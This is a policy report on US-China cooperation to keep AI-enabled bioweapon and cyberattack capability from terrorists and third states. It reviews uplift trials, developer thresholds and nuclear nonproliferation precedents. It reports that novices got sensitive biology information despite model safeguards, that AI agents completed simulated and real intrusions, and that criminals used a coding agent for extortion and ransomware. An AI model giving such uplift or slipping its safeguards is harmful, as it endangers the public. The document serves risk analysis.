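# Great-power cooperation to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and third states

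## What would the great powers be trying to keep, and from whom?

Great-power cooperation on dangerous AI capabilities is the idea that the rival countries leading in artificial intelligence, currently the United States and China, could act together to keep others from using it for mass harm while still competing with each other. The harms officials discuss most are biological weapons and cyberattacks on power grids, banks and other infrastructure. The "others" are people who act for no government, such as terrorist networks, criminal gangs and lone attackers, and third states, meaning every country outside the agreement. Advocates usually cite the precedent of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked against the spread of nuclear weapons while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" with Beijing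 on keeping the most advanced models from terrorists, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

### Frontier models and the few who make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of simple computing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between them to improve the network's answers. The developer ends up with a set of adjusted strengths, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

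Deciding which models count as frontier AI is harder. Laws mostly go by compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* from Third Way, a Washington think tank. South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a figure near 10²⁶ calculations, according to GCSP. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group under Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, defines frontier AI by what it can do instead of by a fixed number, so the line moves with the technology.

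Two governments can agree on a numerical threshold for training effort, and outsiders can often estimate whether a model exceeds it. But such a threshold lets through smaller models built for one purpose, and the World Internet Conference group warns that risk does not depend on size alone. This gap is a particular problem in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI tools made for biology are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter them. A policy that covered only frontier models would not cover those tools.

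Few organisations can build a leading general-purpose system. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer also needs scarce engineers and chips. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. The list is hand-picked, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the group at the frontier is probably smaller. Companies alone made 87 of the 95 models. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

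The two leaders are also close in capability. In March 2026 the best US model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, by the measure in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). New releases will have changed that figure, but a gap anywhere near that size means that neither country can contain dangerous capabilities alone, because a terrorist who was refused by every American system could try a Chinese system nearly as good, and vice versa.

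Using a frontier model is cheap, unlike making one. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, puts the price of access to a model with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad at several hundred dollars. His essay opens a collection by American and Chinese members of a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. The powers have several things to withhold, from the means of making a model to the use of one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose tracking where high-end chips go, guarding the weights of the best models against theft, and having AI companies detect and refuse malicious requests.

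### Uplift

A chip, a file of model weights or a chatbot's answer could give an attacker uplift, which is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with using other tools, such as a search engine. The comparison matters because much dangerous information is already online. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the AI system and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and measure how much better the first group does.

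Chan distinguishes uplift that lets people use existing abilities faster and on a larger scale from uplift that gives someone a new ability. Cyberattacks mostly illustrate the first kind. A criminal who already knows how to break into company networks can work on only a few targets at a time, but with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, he can search hundreds of companies for weak points at once. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by an AI developer about an intruder who had automated 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. In their evidence, which runs to late 2025, AI had mainly sped up known methods of attack.

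In biology, for example, AI could give a beginner the new ability to work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Even with written instructions, this usually takes years of laboratory experience or help from an experienced colleague. AI can supply some of that advice. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. That result is weak evidence of how far a beginner would get with the model, since he would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. Testing this directly on a real weapon could break the law or an arms treaty, so researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

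Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, argues that AI design tools are most dangerous where laboratories lack oversight and materials cross borders easily. If he is right, the powers could reduce the danger by controlling access to laboratories and materials as well as to AI models.

### Terrorists and third states

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI chips from "rogue actors", which they use to mean both terrorist groups and small pariah states. Grouping the two under one term is convenient, but it hides most of the difficulty.

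No one could trust a terrorist group to keep a bargain, because it has no trade to lose and often no territory to defend. Terrorist groups also seldom build their own models because of the cost. They use models that others have built, by opening accounts under false names, downloading models or stealing them. The great powers therefore have to deny them access. Police have some leverage over criminals, who want money and fear arrest, but criminals also depend on AI that others built.

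A third state has far more options than a terrorist group. It can ask for chips, civilian technology or a security guarantee in return for restraint. It can buy technology openly or build its own, as South Korea does. If pressured, it can retaliate or rely on a patron to block the pressure. Dealing with it resembles classic nonproliferation, which uses inducements, inspections and sanctions to stop a weapon from spreading to states that lack it. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese author at Brookings, observes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aimed mainly at states and constrained terrorists indirectly, because governments had to control the materials, companies and people under their jurisdiction.

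A measure that works against terrorists can be useless against a third state, or the reverse. A chatbot that refuses questions about pathogens, run by a company that checks its customers' identities, may well stop a lone attacker but would hardly hinder a government with its own scientists, spies and data centres. Limits on bulk chip sales can slow that government's attempt to train a model, but they do nothing to stop an individual from using an existing model through a subscription. The two targets also overlap, because governments sometimes arm, host or tolerate armed groups, and a capability that reaches a state can spread from there.

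### Where the rivals' interests meet and part

Washington and Beijing have good reason to agree about terrorists. Jake Sullivan, who was US National Security Adviser under President Biden, writes in Mint that terrorist organisations could use AI to threaten both countries, for example by crippling infrastructure or creating novel bioweapons. Neither country would gain from a successful terrorist attack on the other. A contagious disease crosses borders, and Chan adds that an attacker might disguise a strike on one power as the work of the other, so even a failed plot could start a crisis between them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list risks that no single country can manage among the standard reasons why rivals cooperate, and cite Sino-American agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency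 as an example.

People who take part in US-China dialogue emphasize this argument, and they have an interest in its being true. The claim that neither country gains is almost always true of engineered disease, because a pandemic threatens everybody. It only tends to be true of cybercrime, because a criminal gang that robs only the rival's companies does its host country no direct harm, and the host may find it useful.

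The great powers disagree about which third states are dangerous. The United States treats North Korea as an adversary and sanctions it, while China is its treaty ally. Taiwan, where TSMC makes its chips, is a partner of the United States and, in Beijing's view, part of China, so the two could not agree that it is a third state. Each power also wants to strengthen its friends and win new ones. Sullivan expects the United States and China to compete harder to get other countries to adopt their AI, and any refusal to supply a country may lead it to buy from the rival.

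In the Chinese essays in the Brookings collection, Qi and Zheng both endorse cooperation against malicious non-state actors. But Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion" and wants help for developing countries, and Zheng advises against comprehensive regimes of technology denial. They write as private experts, but their position suits a government that courts the developing world. According to GCSP, many developing countries judge AI governance largely by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. They would see a joint US-Chinese restriction on states as two rich suppliers denying them access.

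The great powers could still cooperate against a particular third state. A patron that comes to fear what its own client might do with a dangerous capability may want the same limits on that client as its rival does. Whether their interests overlap in this way depends on the country.

### Two other kinds of restriction

Joint restriction of outsiders differs from arms control, in which the powers limit themselves. An arms control agreement on AI would cap what American and Chinese governments or laboratories may build or use. The closest step so far is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No agreement to limit AI models themselves is in prospect. The US-China AI dialogue, the government talks the two countries agreed to in September 2026, would not restrain either side's AI and has no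 means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Chan, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

That need not prevent joint restriction. Zheng describes the aim of such restriction as limiting what non-state actors can get, without constraining either country's AI development. A rule about what a public chatbot may answer still binds the American or Chinese company that runs it, but it leaves both governments free to develop whatever they like for themselves.

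The other source of confusion is that the powers also restrict each other. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, and Bucknall and colleagues describe those controls as explicitly designed to protect an American lead in AI. China has responded with controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. These measures use the same tools as nonproliferation, and American strategists often classify them as nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, discuss export controls in their chapter on the subject. If the United States proposed tracking chips to keep them from terrorists, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether China was the real target.

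Cooperation can also be looser than joint work. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue an agreed goal separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Two governments that each ordered their own companies to refuse help with pathogens would be coordinating, and they would need no shared laboratory and very little trust.

### Four tests

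Proposals and precedents in this field tend to fail in one of four places, so it is worth putting the same questions to each.

**Do interests overlap?** This can only be answered for a specific target and a specific harm. GCSP finds that very different governments are beginning to agree on a list of AI's catastrophic risks, but that kind of agreement requires no sacrifice. The test is whether both powers would still want a restriction after each had lost sales or a friendly state's goodwill because of it.

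**Can the item be controlled?** Scarce, bulky things that few people can make are easiest to withhold. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium for this reason. Models are harder to withhold because they are cheap to use, easy to copy and in wide commercial use. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor at Brookings, adds that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprints that make traditional arms control simpler.

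Compliance with some commitments would be easier to check than with others. Anyone can put a test question to a public chatbot and see whether it refuses, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a government has quietly passed a model's weights to an ally. Sullivan notes that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, while counting algorithms is much harder, and working out everything an algorithm can do is harder still. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that testing whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons involves information that states keep secret from each other.

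Washington and Beijing will fall out over Taiwan, trade or spying, and either could suspend talks on terrorism to punish the other. The Cold War gives some reason for hope. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites US-Soviet work on preventing accidental nuclear detonations as proof that rivals can cooperate even on matters tied to their competition. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with Moscow the basic design of locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could explain the locks without giving away weapons secrets, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Restrictions on AI would have to last for years, through disputes nobody can foresee. Sullivan recalls that even the one-sentence understanding on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate.

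## How much does AI already help terrorists and criminals?

Whether a joint restriction is worthwhile for Washington and Beijing depends on how much AI helps attackers. For biological weapons, nearly all the evidence comes from experiments. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack made possible by AI, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project on its own. AI-assisted cybercrime has harmed real victims, but few controlled studies have measured how much AI helps the criminals.

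Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) explains that successful biological attacks are very rare, partly because the people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources. If AI could supply the expertise, more of these people would be able to carry out an attack. Researchers have tried to find out how much of it AI can supply.

### Novices in a laboratory

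Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

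All participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They got safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no instructions for the tasks, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks that counted as success, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in keeping human cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely)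 to 2.62.

Most people who study this expected AI to help more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents forecast that 12% of participants would complete the sequence without AI and 27% with it.

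### What the null result shows

The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people finished the sequence that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

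The set-up was also easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a laboratory, materials and pay, none of which a terrorist can count on. But they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help. Many also made little use of what they had. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

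The age of the models also matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to find where they had failed. One of the core tasks began with choosing materials, which can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for right and wrong materials together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the lab work with a choice that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was as high as 41%, though it is unknown how the others would have done with the right materials.

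Much of the failure may therefore have come from bad advice, which is easier to fix than poor laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only the advice, and no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

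Results like these will usually lag behind the newest models. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still at work.

### Work at a computer

Results on planning and analysis have changed much faster. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early experiments that found little benefit from AI. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and measured at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in the accuracy of their answers about making a biological threat. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with AI and without it. But in a 2026 experiment covering eight sets of computer-based biology tasks,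 novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. About nine in ten of the novices with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

One test in that experiment consists of hard questions about why virology procedures go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading human experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61%. The novices scored only about half as high as the models alone because a beginner often doesn't know what to ask and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the newspaper that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

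### Skilled users and the developers' thresholds

A trained biologist can catch many of those errors, so AI may help skilled people more than beginners. Anthropic tested this on 33 people with doctoral-level training before releasing its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 for their written answers to catastrophic biological scenarios, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The judges considered none of the plans fully workable. Published tests of experts, including this one, have generally assessed only written work. According to the METR analysis, trials of expert teams would probably be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work is more dangerous.

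Developers have to make decisions before such evidence exists, so they set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That requires less evidence than showing that the models would help, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that, for beginners, the developers were acting ahead of the evidence.

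Anthropic now uses one threshold, CB-1, for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In the June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both are the developer's judgments about its own product. The first is easier to believe because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, but it concerns attackers who already have money and staff.

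### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the wealthy Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is one detailed historical case of such an attacker. It had already tried biological weapons for years. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult set up a weapons laboratory in 1990, made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near US military bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax spores over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but the release injured no one.

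Aum Shinrikyo had intent, money, a laboratory and a lead biologist, but the cult did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied what went wrong, with help from insiders, some of whom were on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, gave part of the explanation when he presented the study's first edition. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

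AI would remove some of these obstacles but not others, and would help most with planning. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI speeds up research and sourcing, while growing, stabilising, testing and releasing an organism remain physical work. Every step has to succeed in turn. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project has less than a 1% chance, so help with two or three of them changes little.

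If AI helps a little with every step, the gains multiply. Raising the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 70% would raise the overall chance from under 1% to about 8%. The trial gives some support for this pattern, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the researchers estimated a gain of only about 1.3 times for the whole core sequence, again with a wide interval, so the gains do not seem to have compounded much.

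Hands-on laboratory skill may also be less of a barrier than it was in 1990. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep human cells alive within eight weeks, far more than the researchers expected. Growing cells is far from making a weapon, but people can already learn from videos some of what Danzig said they had to learn at the bench.

Less is known about spreading the agent than about the other obstacles. In the Brookings collection, Chan worries that AI could help with dispersal, which he calls a key bottleneck. No published trial has tested this, and for obvious reasons none is likely to.

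Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, also concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum. AI could help a group like that by shortening the time between attempts or explaining why the last one failed, even if no single attempt became likely to succeed. Bleek counts only one other known non-state effort of this kind, the anthrax letters of 2001, so any lesson from Aum rests on very few cases.

### Cyberattacks

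Computer intrusion requires no laboratory work, so an AI agent can carry out much of it unaided. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploration to full control, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

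AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models then beat that trend.

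These scores measure what a model can do alone, not how much it would help a human attacker. They also overstate the models' abilities, because the attacker starts inside the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but does not claim to know how the model would do against a well-defended one. Later, in July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, though no criminal was directing them.

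Most evidence of AI use in actual crimes comes from the developers, who can see what their customers do. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described an extortionist who used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. It also described a criminal who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic judged that he could not have written or repaired its main parts without Claude.

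AI let the extortionist work faster and on a larger scale, and it gave the ransomware seller an ability he had lacked. No one has yet shown that kind of gain in biology outside a computer. But a developer sees only its own accounts and chooses which cases to publish. No one knows how many criminals use other companies' models, or open-weight models, which are usually somewhat weaker but refuse fewer requests.

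### Novices, skilled groups and small states

In mid-2025, AI gave modest practical help to a lone beginner trying to make a biological weapon, and that help has probably grown since. It already gives substantial help to beginners in cybercrime. This matters for any joint policy because the evidence that AI helps beginners is weakest for biological weapons, the harm that would most alarm both governments.

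Skilled groups probably gain more from AI than unskilled ones, because they can judge its answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents let less experienced people use specialised biological design tools and let experts try far more designs. Better advice would matter most to a group much like Aum, which had a laboratory, some training and years of patience. No published laboratory trial has tested such people, so the strongest reason for concern about terrorists rests on written exercises and inference.

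Small states are harder to assess. A government can hire scientists, buy equipment legally and give a team a decade, so it faces fewer of the obstacles that defeated Aum, and AI might do more to save it time than to give it new abilities. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers applies more to a state than to most terrorist groups. In cyber operations, a small state already has trained hackers, and AI agents could multiply their output. No public study measures how much AI helps a government team, and the governments that could run one have good reason to keep the result secret.

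## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union work together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons?

The best-known case of rivals cooperating to restrict outsiders was aimed at governments, even though governments have more ways around a restriction than terrorists do. In 1963 the US Defense Department predicted that eight more countries would build nuclear weapons, for a total of twelve, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Nine countries have them today. Knox and Squassoni write that most observers think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 did the most to halt the spread. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted that treaty together while the Soviets were arming North Vietnam against American troops.

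### What each side feared

The Soviet government's greatest fear was a West German bomb. In the early 1960s Washington was considering a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet with crews from several countries that would carry American nuclear missiles. American officials hoped, among other things, that sharing weapons would keep allies from building their own. Soviet leaders thought the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

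They also feared China, which had fallen out with Moscow and was close to building a bomb. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was ready to accept a text that would have allowed the NATO fleet, because he wanted an agreement that would hold back China as well as West Germany, according to Soviet records discussed in the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*. Władysław Gomułka, Poland's communist leader, accused him of caring more about stopping China than West Germany. Polish and East German objections blocked the agreement, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

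Washington also worried about China and about allies it could not control. France had built its own bomb and was defying American leadership in NATO. In a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti adds that American leaders learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba to keep nuclear decisions in as few hands as possible.

The two governments took three more years to agree on what "proliferation" meant. In 1966 President Johnson, with mid-term elections approaching, told his Secretary of State to accept wording that barred nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". This wording ruled out the NATO fleet. The United States could still station its own weapons in allied countries and plan their use with allies, as long as only the American president could authorise firing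 them. In 1967 the two powers put a joint draft before the disarmament committee in Geneva, which they chaired together. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

### What everyone else got

Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or accept them. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not going into bombs. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to negotiate towards disarmament. They also gain some confidence that their neighbours will not get the bomb, which for many countries probably mattered more than the rest.

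Many of them thought this was a bad deal, and some of the bluntest complaints came from inside the Soviet bloc. In March 1967 Romania's leaders, Nicolae Ceaușescu and Ion Gheorghe Maurer, spent two days in Moscow arguing over the draft treaty with Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, and his premier, Alexei Kosygin. Ceaușescu objected that the draft did not oblige the nuclear powers to disarm or to promise not to attack countries without the bomb. He also complained that it had no rules on inspections, and called this omission a "blank check" for Washington to meddle in civilian nuclear programmes abroad. He said the treaty would "put a wolf in charge of guarding the sheep". Maurer said that without the treaty "our hands will not be tied", and Brezhnev asked whether this meant Romania was thinking of building a bomb.

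Brezhnev and Kosygin told the Romanians that the countries most likely to build nuclear weapons were on the Western side, and that the Soviet arsenal already protected Romania. A year later, Romania still refused to join a Warsaw Pact statement supporting the draft treaty. American diplomats also had to persuade their allies in NATO and Japan, who haggled over inspections and demanded firmer promises of disarmament. Much of the enforcement began with each superpower pressing its own allies.

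### The theory of collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could work only as both a cartel, in which the superpowers forced unequal rules on everyone else, and a grand bargain, which countries without the bomb accepted because it suited them. Scholars had usually explained it as one or the other.

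If there were only the bargain, most countries would sign, because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one in which every country, including their own, has the bomb. But a few want the bomb whatever others do. If one of them gets it, its neighbours have reason to reconsider, and the bargain starts to fail.

Coercion alone could not have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Cutting off a country's aid, trade or military support also hurts the country that does it, and sometimes loses it an ally. Even two superpowers could do this to only a handful of countries at once, not dozens. Coercion is therefore practical only if most countries willingly forgo nuclear weapons, and most will do so only if they expect someone to stop the rest.

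If Washington threatens to drop a client unless it gives up a nuclear weapons programme, Moscow can offer the client the same support without the condition. The client then keeps its programme, and Washington loses the client to Moscow. Each superpower will therefore apply such pressure only if it trusts the other not to take advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the superpowers agreed on it in private, sometimes disguised it and put the burden on certain other states.

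By one account, the United States and the Soviet Union could have worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as early as the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw more to gain from letting some of its clients have the bomb. They changed their minds because France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became harder for their patrons to manage. Each superpower then grew more willing to enforce nonproliferation, even against its own allies.

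To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when a state refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. As they expected, they found that both superpowers pressured such states and neither tried to win them over with help or reassurance. They also concluded that the treaty system had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

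That is better evidence for how the system worked than for why it began. The superpowers might have reacted to offenders in the same way if something other than unruly allies had brought them together, and Nuti thinks something else did. Until the early 1960s, he argues, the Soviet Union could do only limited damage to the American homeland, so Washington could risk sharing nuclear weapons with its allies to hold NATO together. Once Soviet missiles could devastate the United States, each additional country able to use nuclear weapons put Americans in danger, and preventing war mattered more than pleasing allies. The Soviet Union's main concern, he says, was always Germany. He sees cooperation on proliferation as partly a by-product of two equally vulnerable powers trying to stabilise Europe. Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, points out that the superpowers had already cooperated in founding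 the IAEA in the 1950s and on the partial test ban of 1963, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden change of policy in the mid-1960s.

The Soviet records partly support Nuti's view about Germany. Brezhnev told the Romanians that a treaty without West Germany's signature would be "unthinkable". But he was trying to win over a government that had just opened relations with West Germany, so he had reason to play up the danger. Khrushchev's 1963 offer suggests that China also mattered a good deal.

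The two powers could work together even though they feared different countries. Moscow worried most about West Germany, and Washington worried about China and about its own allies, but one general rule covered them all. This is somewhat encouraging for Washington and Beijing, which also disagree about which third states are dangerous.

The two governments did not enforce the general rule evenly, though. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension", whereas a West German one could start a world war. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet government kept its criticism to itself, partly because a nuclear India might be useful against China. The United States made similar exceptions for its friends. When it had to choose, Nuti writes, "the overall strategic priority clearly trumped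 the non-proliferation one".

### The shafts in the Kalahari

In 1977 the superpowers acted together against South Africa, whose white-minority government had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 3 and 4 July a Soviet satellite passed over a remote site in the Kalahari Desert where the South Africans had drilled two shafts, each about 750 feet deep, for underground nuclear explosions.

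On 6 August 1977, Brezhnev sent President Carter a message about South Africa's secret nuclear test site, asking the United States and other governments to make "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, two days later, according to the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

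An American satellite had photographed the site on 4 July, but it is unclear whether anyone in Washington had studied the pictures before Brezhnev wrote. The reply drafted by Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), suggests that the Americans still needed help. In it he asked Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout, presumably to get better satellite pictures. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, think the Soviet Union took a risk in sharing what it knew, because Washington might have wondered what had led a satellite to that exact patch of desert. The answer could have exposed Moscow's spy in South Africa.

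Moscow had the information, but it had much less influence over South Africa than Western governments did. On 14 August the US Secretary of State wrote to his French counterpart that American intelligence had confirmed the Soviet claim. He said that the United States and France, as the two main suppliers of nuclear equipment and material to South Africa, had "an urgent and grave responsibility" to find out what the site was for (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977). Washington also consulted Britain, West Germany and Israel, and Britain made a parallel protest to South Africa.

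American officials had little time, because an international conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August and they feared that the South Africans would disguise the site if given longer. In a planning paper of 13 August, now in the National Security Archive's collection, they proposed to ask for an inspection and allow only a few days for an answer. They thought South Africa was very unlikely to let inspectors see a real test site, but that it could be acceptable if the South Africans dismantled the site without ever admitting what it was.

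On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had denied any intention of developing nuclear explosives, and he called on the country to open its nuclear programme to international inspection. Three days later its foreign ministry told its embassies that the Kalahari site had nothing to do with testing explosives. South Africa did not carry out a nuclear test there.

The Soviet press accused the United States and its allies of helping South Africa develop a nuclear bomb, but in private Soviet officials were working closely with American ones. An American ambassador described the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's remarks at the United Nations that September as "careful and moderate". The two countries cooperated even though Soviet allies were fighting in the Horn of Africa and nuclear arms talks between the superpowers had stalled.

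Bidgood and Potter consider the evidence strong that the two powers together prevented a South African nuclear test, though they say some details remain unclear. Cooperation was also easier in this case than in most. The Soviet Union already saw South Africa as an enemy, and the National Security Archive's account of the crisis describes Carter's administration as already in conflict with Pretoria over apartheid before it began. Washington risked losing South African help over Rhodesia and Namibia, but it did not have to abandon a close ally.

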